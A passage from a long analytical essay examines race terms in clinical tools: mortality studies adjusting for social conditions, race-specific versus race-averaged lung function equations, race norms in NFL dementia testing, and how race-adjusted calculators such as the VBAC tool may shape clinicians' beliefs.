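The result means that adding social measures to a clinical prediction model will not always shrink its race term. In a model without them, a Hispanic term of 0.84 combines a large advantage with the harm from poor social conditions, which partly cancels it. Adding the measures accounts for the harm separately and leaves the advantage in the term, so the term moves further below 1 and race matters more in the model for this group.

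### Heart disease and COVID-19

A companion study by Jiang He and colleagues at Tulane University used the same survey to study deaths from cardiovascular disease (summarised in I.M. Matters, *Social determinants of health associated with higher CVD mortality rates*, 2023). It followed 50,808 adults for an average of 9.4 years and recorded 2,589 such deaths. The Black–White hazard ratio was 1.54. Adjusting for obesity, high blood pressure and diabetes reduced it to 1.34, adjusting for smoking, exercise and other behaviour reduced it to 1.31, and adjusting for social conditions reduced it to 1.04. The social conditions included unemployment, low income and the lack of a partner (Yawn, *Why are Black adults at greater risk of death from heart disease*, 2023).

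Mousavi and Batty (2025), in *Disparities in cardiovascular disease in black and white Americans*, compared Black and White adults who were already at low risk, rather than adjusting for risk factors. The Black–White hazard ratio for cardiovascular death was 1.58 among people with normal blood pressure, about the same as in the whole sample. It was 2.94 among people with a low score on the Framingham calculator, a standard estimate of heart risk that does not use race. Among people with one of five favourable social conditions it was 1.09, and among those with two it was 0.99.

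The ratio rose again, to 1.31 (confidence interval 0.81 to 2.12), among people with three or more favourable conditions. Mousavi and Batty conclude that rates were essentially the same in both groups, but this interval is wide enough to include a twofold difference among the best-off. All three studies used the same survey over the same years, so they are not fully independent. A flaw in how the survey measured employment, for instance, would affect them all.

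*Race Versus Social Determinants of Health in COVID-19 Hospitalization Prediction* (Howell, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared models for predicting hospitalisation in 2,745 patients who had tested positive for COVID-19, 47% of them Black. It scored each model by area under the curve, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who went to hospital than to one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model based on weight, blood pressure and blood tests scored 0.767. Adding race raised this to 0.777, adding individual and neighbourhood social measures instead raised it to 0.809, and adding both raised it to 0.811.

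Race therefore did almost nothing to improve how well the model ranked patients once the social measures were included. But Howell and colleagues did not measure how much of the racial gap in hospitalisation the social measures explained, and a race term can be fairly large while adding little to the area under the curve. The model also worked less well for Black patients, with a score of 0.781 compared with 0.821 for White patients.

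### Why other studies explained less

Earlier analyses usually found that part of the gap remained. *Racial disparities in adult all-cause and cause-specific mortality among US adults* (Beydoun, Beydoun and colleagues, 2016) used an older round of the national survey, with interviews from 1988 to 1994 and deaths up to 2006. After adjustment for age, sex and income, the Black–White hazard ratio was still 1.44. The gap was widest among men under 50 with incomes above 125% of the poverty line, whose hazard ratio was 2.59 after adjustment for basic demographic factors and 2.08 after adjustment for all measured factors. Among poorer men of the same age, Black and White death rates did not clearly differ.

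The two analyses cover different decades and use different measures, and Beydoun and colleagues counted deaths at any age. Beydoun and colleagues had no data on employment or food insecurity. For health insurance, they recorded only whether people had it, and 91% of Black and 94% of White participants did, so coverage differed little between the groups. Bundy and colleagues grouped government insurance with no insurance, which made the difference much larger. Beydoun and colleagues also treated marital status as a background characteristic, which removed any part of the gap that ran through marriage before they looked for mediators. In the later study, employment, food insecurity, health insurance and marital status account for 62% of the gap, though two of the four are the measures most open to distortion by illness. Much of the disagreement about whether social conditions explain "some"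 or "all" of the gap is therefore about which measures to count.

The shares in the older study cannot be added together either, because Beydoun and colleagues tested their mediators one at a time. Income accounted for 40% of the gap and education for 19%, but people with more education usually earn more, so the two figures partly cover the same deaths.

Other studies point in different directions:

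- *Can lifestyle factors explain racial and ethnic inequalities in all-cause mortality* followed 465,073 US adults. With education and marital status among the covariates, there were 21.7 more deaths per 10,000 person-years among Black men than among White men, and 11.5 more among Black women than among White women. Drinking, smoking, weight and exercise explained only part of this.
- Fedewa, McClellan and colleagues (2014), in *The association between race and income on risk of mortality*, studied 2,761 people with moderate kidney disease. The Black–White hazard ratio was 1.17 before adjustment and 1.30 after adjustment for income, education, county poverty and clinical factors. Black participants were younger on average, which probably hid some of the difference at first.
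- Nietert, Sutherland and colleagues (2006), in *Demographic and biologic influences on survival in whites and blacks*, followed 2,283 people in Charleston, South Carolina, for 40 years. They found no clear racial difference in survival after adjusting for social position and heart-risk factors together.

The kidney study divided household income at a single point, $20,000 a year. That is a very rough measure, so the remaining 1.30 probably includes much of the effect of income that it missed.

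### Mothers and infants

The strongest evidence that income does not fully explain the racial gap comes from birth records. Kennedy-Moulton, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Maternal and Infant Health Inequality*, linked records of about two million first births in California from 2007 to 2016 to the parents' tax returns, which measure income much better than a survey question. In the richest 5% of families, 14.0% of babies with Black mothers weighed less than 2,500 grams at birth, compared with 7.4% of babies with White mothers in the poorest 5%. The gap between Black and White mothers was roughly constant across the income range.

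The results for deaths are less certain than the paper's summary suggests. Infant mortality was 6.4 per 1,000 births for Black families in the top tenth of incomes and 5.8 for White families in the bottom tenth. Within a year of giving birth, 4.3 per 10,000 Black mothers in the top fifth of incomes died, compared with 2.7 per 10,000 White mothers in the bottom fifth. Both differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76 and p = 0.45), because so few deaths occurred in each group. Even so, a high income gave Black families no detectable advantage over the poorest White families. In the population as a whole, infant mortality still fell with income, from 7.1 per 1,000 in the poorest 5% of families to 3.4 in the richest.

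The national gap in infant mortality is not closing. Alexander, Alexander and Root (2026), in *Decomposition of Black and White Infant Mortality Rates*, report 10.7 deaths per 1,000 births for infants of Black mothers in 2024 and 4.3 for infants of White mothers. The difference had narrowed to 6.0 by 2019 and then widened to 6.4. They attribute 68% of it to Black mothers' babies being born early more often, and 32% to higher death rates among babies born at the same stage of pregnancy. This split does not explain why the gap exists, because social conditions can affect early birth and the analysis did not include income or education.

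### One interview and a lifetime of exposure

Most of these studies measured people's circumstances once, often in middle age. A 60-year-old who reports a good income may have grown up in poverty, and a child's neighbourhood, diet and schooling can affect health decades later. Even the tax records in California covered only the two years before each birth.

Income also doesn't capture wealth. *Relative Roles* notes that Black families have only a fraction of the savings and property of White families with the same income. Many surveys put all high earners in one category, which began at $84,000 a year in the national survey, even though some of the largest racial differences in health are among people with high incomes. School quality varies too, so the same number of years of education can lead to different jobs and earnings.

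In *Cumulative Lifespan Stress, Inflammation, and Racial Disparities in Mortality*, Spears, Gorelik and colleagues (2026) studied 1,554 adults in the St Louis area. They combined reports of childhood maltreatment, adult trauma, stressful events and discrimination with income, education and parents' education into a single score for lifetime stress, and measured two markers of inflammation in the blood. During up to 17 years of follow-up, 25.3% of the Black participants and 11.9% of the White participants died. Stress and inflammation together accounted for 49.3% of the difference in survival time between the two groups.

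In Spears and colleagues' path estimates, only about a quarter of the difference passed through the stress score, and roughly another quarter passed through inflammation unrelated to the score. More than half remained unexplained, even though the study had better information on people's lives than the national survey. The study had no measure of neighbourhood deprivation or access to care, and Spears and colleagues caution that their analysis does not establish causes.

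Kaufman and colleagues' warning against inferring a genetic cause from a remaining gap applies here too. Inflammation is measured in the body, but it can result from pollution, poor sleep or stress that a questionnaire missed. A gap that disappears does not rule out a genetic contribution either, since effects in opposite directions can cancel out, as they partly do for Hispanic adults.

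## Separate standards of normal for lung function and cognitive tests

The studies in the previous section started from death rates, which researchers can compare directly between groups. Lung function is harder to compare because doctors compare each result with an expected value, which harmful conditions may already have lowered.

Suppose adults who grew up in clean air can breathe out 4.0 litres on average, and polluted air in childhood has reduced this by half a litre for everyone in one district. Researchers set a standard for the district by measuring residents who have never smoked and have no known lung disease, and find an average of 3.5 litres. A resident who breathes out 3.5 litres scores 100% of the expected value, the same as someone who grew up in clean air and breathes out 4.0. Excluding smokers and people with lung disease does not remove the effect of pollution, because it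 reached everyone. A resident's lung function also has to fall lower than other people's before doctors see an abnormal result.

The American Thoracic Society (2023) gave this as a reason to stop using separate racial standards, warning that they may mask the effects of different exposures and add to health disparities by "norming differences in pulmonary function". But a group's lower average could also be harmless, for example if it came from body build. A separate standard would then be right, because a shared one would label healthy people as ill.

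### One reading under two equations

Spirometry measures two main volumes. Forced vital capacity (FVC) is all the air a person can blow out after a deep breath, and FEV1 is the part that comes out in the first second. A low ratio of FEV1 to FVC suggests narrowed airways, as in asthma. When the ratio is normal but one or both volumes are low, the lungs may be small or stiff, and the patient needs more tests.

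Baugh, Adegunsoye and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Race-Neutral System of Pulmonary Function Test Results Interpretation*, apply both kinds of equation to several invented patients. One is a 50-year-old Black firefighter, 165 cm tall, who has had a dry cough for four months and is increasingly short of breath. His FEV1 is 2.26 litres and his FVC is 3.1 litres.

The doctor first needs the expected FEV1. The GLI-2012 equation for Black patients predicts about 2.83 litres for a healthy man of the patient's age and height. The race-averaged equation, GLI-Global, predicts about 3.10 litres. The patient's reading is therefore 80% of the predicted value under the first equation and 73% under the second.

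The doctor then calculates a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the reading and the expected value. The lower limit of normal, the 5th percentile, is a z-score of about −1.64. The firefighter's z-score is −1.37 under the race-specific equation, which counts as normal, and −1.79 under the race-averaged equation, which counts as abnormal. The ratio of his two volumes is normal under both equations, because the race adjustment changes the expected values of both volumes by a similar proportion.

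In the story, the abnormal result leads to a scan, a bronchoscopy and a diagnosis of sarcoidosis, a disease in which clumps of inflammatory cells form in the lungs. Treatment improves his breathing within three months. Baugh and colleagues think the race-specific result could have delayed the diagnosis. Because the case is invented, it illustrates how a doctor might miss a disease but is not evidence of how often that happens.

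*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (2023) covered 8,431 Black and White patients. Switching to the race-averaged equation raised the share of Black patients with a restrictive pattern, meaning low lung volume, from 26.8% to 37.5%, and lowered it among White patients from 22.6% to 18.0%.

*Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (Russell, Han and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the tests of 7,877 patients, 89% of them Black, at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta and found a similar change. The share of Black patients with an abnormal FEV1 rose from 37.4% to 52.1%. The new equation moved 1,031 Black patients from normal to abnormal and none the other way, because it predicts a higher FEV1 for every Black patient. Among White patients, the share with an abnormal FEV1 fell from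 48.0% to 38.0%.

The choice of equation also affects children's results. In *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis*, Chang, Burkle and colleagues (2025) tested 1,533 children and found that the race-averaged equation identified reduced lung function in two to four times as many Black children with asthma or its symptoms as race-specific equations did.

These figures don't show which equation is right. A newly abnormal result may reflect disease that the old equation missed, or it may be a false alarm. A White patient whose result becomes normal may have early disease that the new equation misses.

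### How separate standards became routine

Adibi and Sadatsafavi trace the practice from the 1840s, when John Hutchinson, an English doctor who worked for a life insurance company, made the spirometer a respected instrument. Samuel Cartwright, a plantation doctor who defended slavery, was the first to report spirometer results by race, and claimed that Black people's lungs had a "deficiency" of 20%. After the American Civil War, Benjamin Gould reported from a study of Union soldiers that lung capacity was 4–12% lower in Black soldiers.

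The modern correction dates from 1974, when Rossiter and Weill compared Black and White asbestos workers. They attributed the difference in lung volume to body build and proposed a factor of 1.132 between the two standards, which makes the expected volume about 12% lower for a Black worker. Using the factor therefore treated the whole gap as harmless, although the men studied worked with a dust that scars the lungs. If Black workers had the dustier jobs, using it would have counted part of the damage as normal.

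In a survey of 181 lung function laboratories in the United States and Canada, published in 1990, 53% made no adjustment for ethnicity. Most of the rest used a fixed factor between 1.10 and 1.15. The American Thoracic Society and European Respiratory Society did not recommend race-specific equations until 2005.

In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, published GLI-2012, which had separate predictions for White, African American, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people and used an average of the four for everyone else. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* reports that GLI-2012 predicts 10–15% less air for African Americans than for White people, so the gap remained about as large as the old fixed correction. In an example from PNHP, an American doctors' organisation, one commonly used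 equation puts an FEV1 of 3.5 litres at 91% of predicted for a six-foot, 40-year-old Black man and 78% for a White man of the same age and height.

In 2022 the Global Lung Function Initiative introduced GLI-Global, an equation that uses the same measurements as before but weights them so that each of the four groups counts equally, regardless of size. The equation is therefore subject to the same faults in the data. Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that all the African American measurements came from the United States, and that at some sites investigators gave every participant the same racial label.

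### How much of the gap the new equation treats as harm

The Global Lung Function Initiative removed race from the formula without deciding how much of the racial gap is damage. Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that any averaged equation still implies an answer, and they calculate it. They start by dividing each person's lung function into two parts:

**measured function = ideal function − deficit**

Ideal function is what the person's lungs would have achieved without harmful exposures, and the deficit is what social and environmental conditions have taken away. Nobody can observe either part separately. For a comparison of Black and White adults, they define φ (phi) as the share of the gap that comes from the difference in deficits:

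**φ = (average Black deficit − average White deficit) ÷ Black–White gap in measured function**

φ is the share of the gap due to social harm. If φ is 0, a separate Black standard is correct, and if φ is 1, Black patients should have the White standard. GLI-Global's prediction for a Black patient lies between GLI-2012's Black and White predictions. The implied φ is the difference between the GLI-Global and Black predictions, divided by the difference between the White and Black predictions.

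Adibi and Sadatsafavi estimated this fraction from the FEV1 of adults in the US national health survey for 2007–2012, 2,089 of them Black. They tried different values of φ and kept the one whose z-scores came closest to GLI-Global's. The result was 62% for Black adults and 39% for Asian adults. Matching percent of predicted instead of z-scores gave 63% and 40%.

An earlier analysis by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others (2025) estimated that social conditions account for 26.3% of the Black–White gap in FEV1 and 6.6% of the Asian–White gap. Using GLI-Global therefore amounts to assuming that social harm explains more than twice as much of the gap for Black adults as that study estimated.

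The difference is large enough to change the firefighter's diagnosis. If the race-averaged prediction of 3.10 litres lies 62% of the way from 2.83 litres to the White prediction, the White prediction is about 3.26 litres. With a φ of 26.3%, his expected FEV1 would be about 2.94 litres and his reading 77% of predicted. His z-score would be roughly −1.55, just inside the normal range. His reading would be abnormal only if φ were above about 40%.

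The 62% results from the developers' decision to weight four groups equally, so it is not evidence about lungs. If they had weighted the groups by their share of the US population, most of which is White, the prediction would have been closer to the White one and the implied φ higher. Adibi and Sadatsafavi also present the figure as a description of the method.

The 26.3% estimate depends on what a survey recorded about adults' lives. Crude measures leave part of a social effect in the race term, as the measurement-error formula showed, so the true φ could be well above 26.3%. It could also be lower if poor lung health reduced some people's incomes rather than the other way round.

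Vyas and Levy (2026) point out in *From Recommendation to Reality* that the recommended equations for lung volumes, and for how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood, are still based entirely on data from people of European descent. Applying them to Black patients amounts to assuming a φ of 1, which goes further than GLI-Global.

At Grady, this change raised the share of Black patients with an abnormal total lung capacity from 6.7% to 40.8%. Russell and colleagues attribute part of the increase to the hospital's old standards. The standard for men dated from 1964 and was based on supposedly healthy people, many of whom used tobacco. The hospital then lowered it by 12% for Black patients. Smoking in the reference group may have lowered the standard for everybody, just as pollution did in the imaginary district.

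### Body proportions and childhood conditions

In *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, Shah, Diao and colleagues tested how far body measurements, social conditions and exposures account for the racial gap in lung function. They studied 159,893 adults aged 40 to 80 who had never smoked and had no lung symptoms or disease. UK Biobank, a large British health study, supplied 156,526 of them, and the US national survey supplied 3,367. After adjustment for age and sex, Black participants' FVC was 871 millilitres lower than White participants' in Britain and 687 millilitres lower in the United States.

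The researchers added variables one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the predictions. Standing height explained only 17% of the Black–White gap in Britain and 5% in the United States. Among Hispanic Americans, who were about 6 cm shorter than White Americans on average, height explained more than the whole gap with White Americans.

Sitting height, which reflects trunk length, explained a further 8% of the Black–White gap in Britain and 26% in the United States. The Black and White Americans in the study were almost equally tall, at 167.1 and 166.7 cm, but Black participants' sitting height was 2.3 cm lower. A shorter trunk has less room for the lungs. Once standing and sitting height were in the model, income, education, immigration status and current exposure to smoke or polluted air added almost nothing.

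The share of a gap that social conditions explain depends on the order in which variables enter the model, so a small share does not show that social conditions are unimportant. When two variables explain the same part of a gap, that part is attributed to the one entered first. Without body measurements in the model, social measures explained 6–8% of the racial differences in Britain and 10–38% in the United States, a range that includes the 26.3% from the earlier study. Adjusting for body size first may also hide part of the effect of childhood poverty, which can limit growth.

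Shah and colleagues similarly warn that a person's current circumstances may not capture harm to the lungs, which they suggest builds up over a lifetime, especially in childhood and adolescence while the lungs are developing. They add that body measurements may already reflect some of these early effects. *Indices of childhood socioeconomic status and dysanapsis among older adults*, a study of airway size, describes social position as a known predictor of early growth and lung function. Sanja Stanojevic, who helped develop both sets of GLI equations, attributes the differences between populations to many exposures over the life course in *Is lung function in a race against time?* (Cooper and Stanojevic, 2024).

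Trunk length is an uncertain sign of early hardship, though. Poor nutrition in childhood usually shortens the legs more than the trunk, but the Black participants had relatively short trunks, so some of the difference in proportions may be unrelated to deprivation.

The 26% may also be too high. Part of the US survey had no record of sitting height, so the researchers estimated it with a model that was trained on the British data and included race among its inputs. The estimated heights therefore contain some information about race. In the British data, which needed no such estimates, the figure was 8%. Even 26% would leave most of the Black–White gap unexplained.

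Shah and colleagues built a new race-free equation that uses sitting height and waist circumference. Its average error for Black participants was 24% lower than GLI-Global's in the American data and 13% lower in the British data. Error is the difference between the predicted volume and the volume that healthy volunteers breathed out, so an equation can have a low error by predicting people's lung volume as it is, including the effects of any harm to their lungs. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if some volunteers have undetected disease, a close fit can make poorer health look normal.

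### Checking a standard against illness and death

Doctors can check a kidney equation against a direct measurement of how fast the kidneys filter blood. Vyas and Levy point out that lung function has no such gold standard, and think this is one reason hospitals have been slower to change. Nobody can observe how much air an ill patient would breathe out if they were healthy. Researchers have therefore tested the equations by how well the resulting scores predict symptoms, hospital stays and death.

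Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe several such studies. In 2012 Burney and Hooper found that Black and White adults with the same FVC in litres had the same risk of death. Gaffney and colleagues later found that Black participants' higher death rate in a US survey disappeared after adjustment for FVC, either in litres or as a percent of predicted on the White standard. If Black adults' lower lung volumes were harmless, they should have had a lower risk of death than White adults with the same FVC. Race-specific scores obscured the risk, because Black patients were more likely to die than White patients with the same score.

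Non, Bailey and colleagues (2023), in *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea*, found that race-specific equations were no better than race-neutral ones at predicting breathlessness or the condition of the lungs on scans. The race-specific GLI-2012 and race-neutral GLI-Global equations also rank people almost equally well by their risk of hospital admission, new lung disease and death on the transplant waiting list.

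But predicting death is a questionable test of a lung function standard. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tried a deliberately absurd equation that predicts the same FEV1 for everyone, regardless of age, sex or height. In people with or at risk of lung disease, it predicted death within ten years better than the real equations, with an area under the curve of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for GLI-Global and 0.604 for GLI-2012. The likely reason is that FEV1 falls with age, so a score that doesn't adjust for age partly measures how old someone is.

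A similar problem affects the comparison by race. Black Americans die earlier for many reasons besides lung disease, so a score that rates their lung function lower will predict death better even if the extra deaths have other causes. Equal risk of death across races at the same lung volume is consistent with lung damage but does not prove it.

Vyas and Levy report that Black patients whose results became abnormal under GLI-Global also lost lung function faster over time, which suggests that many of them had real disease. Vyas was the first author of the study behind this finding, *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025). The finding supports using the race-averaged equation in the clinic more directly than the mortality studies do, but it does not show that 62% is the right value of φ.

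### The same correction in the clinic and the workplace

A low result can qualify a patient for treatment or disability pay, but it can also keep an applicant from getting a job. Baugh and colleagues use four hypothetical patients, all Black men, to show how the same change in the equation affects different decisions.

| Decision | FEV1 | Race-specific | Race-averaged | Result of the race-averaged score |
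|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a firefighter, aged 22 | 3.3 L | 77% | 69% | Below the 70% standard, so the job offer is put on hold |
| Investigating a cough, aged 50 | 2.26 L | 80% | 73% | Abnormal, so he gets further tests |
| Disability claim, aged 60 | 2.4 L | 84% | 78% | Below the 80% threshold, so he qualifies |
| Lung cancer surgery, aged 62 | 0.72 L, expected after surgery | 31% | 29% | Below the 30% threshold, so he needs an exercise test first |

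In these examples, the applicant and the cancer patient both go ahead after extra tests. In practice, the applicant might lose the job, and the surgeon might not offer the operation. Vyas and Levy cite a study by Bonner and colleagues suggesting that surgeons may be less willing to operate on Black patients whose scores are lower under the new equation.

A full switch from GLI-2012 to GLI-Global would change the classification of about 12.5 million Americans, according to projections from the 2007–2012 survey. Findings of low volume with a normal ratio would increase by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Disability payments would rise by about $1.1 billion a year for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans. About 754,000 more Black adults would fail the lung standard for firefighters, and 1.27 million White adults who now fail it would pass.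 Most of these adults will never apply to be firefighters, so the number of jobs at stake is smaller.

Regulators have used race adjustment to protect Black workers. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration required a race-specific factor in lung tests for people who work with cotton dust, so that employers would not turn away Black applicants for having lower lung volumes. The agency's standard still recommends a race-specific equation.

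Adibi and Sadatsafavi explain that race-specific scores have about the same distribution in every racial group, so a cut-off excludes similar proportions of healthy Black and White applicants. Race-averaged scores are lower on average for Black people, but a given score corresponds to about the same risk of illness or death for patients of any race. When groups differ in both average lung volume and outcomes, no single equation can produce scores with both properties.

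The US Department of Veterans Affairs quickly adopted the race-free kidney equation in 2021, but Vyas and Levy report that it paused the switch to GLI-Global, citing the need for more evidence on disability pay and cancer surgery. The department has also questioned projections of how much disability pay would change, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*. *The Time for Race-Neutral Pulmonary Function Norms is Now* (2024) reports that six of the eight facilities in one of the department's regional networks had already switched to race-free standards.

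Other institutions are also changing at different speeds. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts underway to end race based lung function assessments* describes how doctors and researchers persuaded the American Medical Association to advise against using race in lung tests in its guides to rating permanent impairment. In a 2026 survey of 66 clinicians, about half said their laboratories had adopted GLI-Global. Vyas and Levy suspect the national share is lower, because the sample came mostly from academic hospitals.

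Many doctors do not understand the change. Only half of those 66 clinicians correctly answered two questions about how results would shift under the new equation. *Teaching Internal Medicine Residents to Critically Appraise the Role of Race* (Bhatia-Lin, Bhakta and colleagues, 2025) reports that 78% of participants in a teaching session for trainee doctors said beforehand that they did not know how race-specific equations differ from race-neutral ones.

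Vyas and Levy argue that hospitals should switch now, because race-specific equations have already delayed the diagnosis and treatment of lung disease in Black patients. They regard the extra disability pay as an overdue correction rather than a redistribution. Their argument is strong when the test is used to detect harm or compensate for it, but weaker for hiring, where an applicant with damaged lungs may also lose a job.

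Baugh and colleagues recommend that employers and surgeons treat the spirometry result as one piece of evidence and directly measure the ability they care about, through an exercise test or a firefighting simulation. They know of no systematic evidence on whether, or how much, reduced lung function affects a firefighter's work, so the 70% standard is hard to defend with either equation.

### Race norms in the NFL's dementia tests

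Psychologists have also used separate racial standards, known as race norms, in tests of memory and thinking. As with lung volume, the examiner compares a person's raw score with the scores of similar healthy people. One widely used set of norms, by the neuropsychologist Robert Heaton and colleagues, adjusts for age, sex, years of education and race. Healthy Black adults scored lower than White adults on average, so race norms were meant to prevent a single cut-off from labelling too many of them impaired.

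The norms had the opposite effect when Black people had to prove an impairment to receive compensation. In 2013 the National Football League (NFL) agreed to settle claims by thousands of retired players over brain injuries, and a federal court approved the settlement in 2015. Players could receive money for dementia if their test scores were far enough below the level expected for them. The settlement did not require race norms, but many doctors who examined players used them.

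Suppose that healthy men of a certain age and education average 50 points on a memory test if they are White and 44 if they are Black, with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that a claim requires a score at least 1.8 standard deviations below the average for the player's race. A White player then qualifies at 32 points and a Black player at 26. If both score 30, only the White player gets paid. Of two players who scored 50 before their injuries, a Black player has to lose 24 points to qualify and a White player 18.

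The lower average in cognitive tests should be treated differently from the lower average in lung tests. Polluted air damages the lungs, and a lung test should detect that damage. But bad schooling can lower a person's score on a memory or vocabulary test without any brain disease, so a dementia test should allow for it. Race is a poor way to allow for schooling, because players of the same race went to schools of very different quality.

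The norms already included years of education, but years do not measure the quality of that education. Many older Black Americans went to segregated schools with less money and shorter terms. In 2002 the neuropsychologist Jennifer Manly and her colleagues compared older Black and White people in northern Manhattan who had the same number of years of schooling and no dementia. The Black participants scored lower on many of the tests. When they adjusted for reading level, as a measure of the quality of schooling, most of the differences were no longer statistically significant.

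Two retired Black players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued the NFL over the norms in August 2020. The judge dismissed the case in March 2021 but ordered the parties in the original settlement to address the problem through mediation. In June 2021 the league promised to stop using race norms, and in March 2022 the judge approved changes that barred the use of race in scoring and allowed past tests to be rescored.

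In August 2022 the settlement's administrator reported that about half of the first 646 Black men whose tests were rescored now qualified for benefits. Sixty-one met the standard for early to moderate dementia, and their awards averaged more than $600,000. Nearly 250 more had milder decline, which entitled them to up to $35,000 of further testing and treatment.

The new scores do not show how many of these men have a brain disease. Some may have always scored low because of poor schooling, and the old norms may have classified them correctly. Comparing each man with his own earlier results would avoid a racial standard, and Baugh and colleagues recommend the same for lung function. But this is possible for a retired player only if he took the tests early in his career.

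## How a race term can make a disparity look expected

Race norms hide a gap between groups by comparing each person only with their own group. A race term in a clinical prediction model can also lead doctors to expect a gap, even though the model sets no standard of normal. The strength of the evidence varies. Records from thousands of patients show that the kidney equation's race term reduced the transplant waiting time credited to Black patients, but the common claim that doctors mistake race terms for biology rests mostly on indirect evidence.

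### What doctors infer from a race term

A doctor who notices that a calculator lowers every Black patient's score has to guess why, because the formula doesn't include an explanation. If the doctor guesses that the cause is biological, they have little reason to look for a cause they could address, such as the patient being unable to afford a drug. *How Should Educators and Publishers Eliminate Racial Essentialism?* (Tsai, 2022) argues that racial essentialism, the belief that racial categories reflect inherent biological differences, worsens medical learners' prejudice and reduces their empathy.

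Many of the teachers of medicine surveyed for *Medical educators’ perceptions of race in clinical practice* considered race important for understanding disease risk and treatment, and often explained this in language that suggested biological differences. Many who did not regard race as biological still gave answers that implied it was.

*Self-fulfilling prophecy* (2023), a press release about a study led by Ebiere Okah, describes a 2021 survey of 689 American family physicians at academic institutions. Physicians who attributed racial differences in health to genes or culture were more likely to use race when caring for patients. Those who attributed the differences to social conditions were neither more nor less likely to do so. Okah and colleagues surveyed the physicians only once, so they could not tell whether the beliefs lead doctors to use race or whether years of using race-adjusted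 tools teach doctors the beliefs, and only the second would count against race terms.

Experiments outside medicine show that a brief mention of a racial difference can change what people believe. Researchers gave a nationally representative sample of 559 adults different news stories, or none. People who read about a racial difference in the genetic risk of heart attacks believed more strongly in essential racial differences than people who read that race is a social construction or who read nothing. A story presenting race as a genetic fact had about the same effect. In a school experiment, 135 pupils in grades 7 to 9 studied skeletons and genetic disease, and some had lessons that mentioned racial differences. Over three months, those pupils came to believe in larger genetic differences between races than their classmates did. Both experiments used explicitly genetic material, and neither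 involved doctors. A calculator that asks for age, weight and race does not mention genes, so its effect may be weaker.

*Challenging Race-Based Medicine Through Historical Education About the Social Construction of Race* (Skinner-Dorkenoo, Rogbeer and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 356 undergraduates that dealt more directly with clinical tools. Before answering questions about doctors' decisions, one group read about how Americans created and changed racial categories and about a biracial teenager whom doctors denied treatment after a race correction, then discussed both with a partner. The other group answered the questions without this preparation. In one scenario, a doctor corrects a Black man's worrying kidney results for race and decides that nothing is wrong. In another, a doctor uses the birth calculator to advise a Hispanic woman against a vaginal birth.

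Students who had the lesson agreed less with the doctors' decisions, averaging 2.91 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.76. Opinions about race-adjusted care can shift after a short reading and about twenty minutes of discussion. But Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues asked their questions immediately after a story about harm, and did not check whether the change lasted. They also tested how beliefs about race affect trust in race terms, while critics are concerned with how race terms affect beliefs about race.

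None of these studies directly tested whether a race term leads doctors to misread the racial gap, though such a test would be easy to design. Researchers could show some doctors a calculator with a race term and others the same calculator without one, then ask what causes the gap and what they would do for the patient. Misreading is plausible and fits the surveys, but nobody knows how often a race term causes it.

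### The birth calculator and self-fulfilling predictions

In 2007 a US research network published a calculator that estimated a woman's chance of giving birth vaginally if she tried labour after an earlier caesarean. It used her age, body mass index, earlier vaginal births, the reason for the caesarean, and her race and ethnicity. According to *Automating Racism* (Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues, 2024), it gave Black and Hispanic women chances 5 to 15 percentage points lower, on average, than White women with the same clinical factors. A low score mattered because the network had also found that women who tried labour with a score below 60% had twice the complications of women with similar scores who scheduled a caesarean.

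Critics argued that the scores would lead doctors to steer Black and Hispanic women towards surgery. In December 2024, *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues) still described this effect on counselling as a hypothesis. Rubashkin and colleagues published the first direct evidence for it that same month. In 2019 and 2020 they interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 pregnant or recently pregnant patients at four US sites, and recorded 14 prenatal visits.

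At one site, doctors offered a vaginal birth only to women who scored above 63%. Chloe, a Black patient with a score of 25%, asked her obstetrician about a vaginal birth and heard that they would schedule a caesarean. Only after she pressed for reasons did the obstetrician mention her weight, her age and her race. Beatriz, who had a Hispanic mother and a White father, scored 40% as Hispanic and 56% as White, and her obstetrician suggested recording her as White. A White patient with a score of 77% heard that the factors were in her favour, and was still free to choose a caesarean, which she did. (All the names are pseudonyms.)

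Patients cannot easily object to a race term they do not know about. *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms*, a national survey, found that few Americans recalled a clinician telling them that their race had been used.

Some clinicians ignored the scores. Destiny, a Black patient with a score of 12%, wanted to try labour. Her obstetrician supported her even though a colleague objected, and she gave birth vaginally. But more than one hospital used cut-offs. In a national survey of nurse-midwives that Rubashkin and colleagues cite, 40% said the physicians they worked with required the calculator, and another 21% said low scores were used to discourage or rule out a vaginal birth.

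These interviews show that the race term changed what some women were told and what some doctors would allow. They do not support the paper's claim that the calculator led fewer minority women to try labour. Rubashkin and colleagues did not measure how many women tried labour, and 28 of their 31 patients came from Northern California, where neither hospital used cut-offs.

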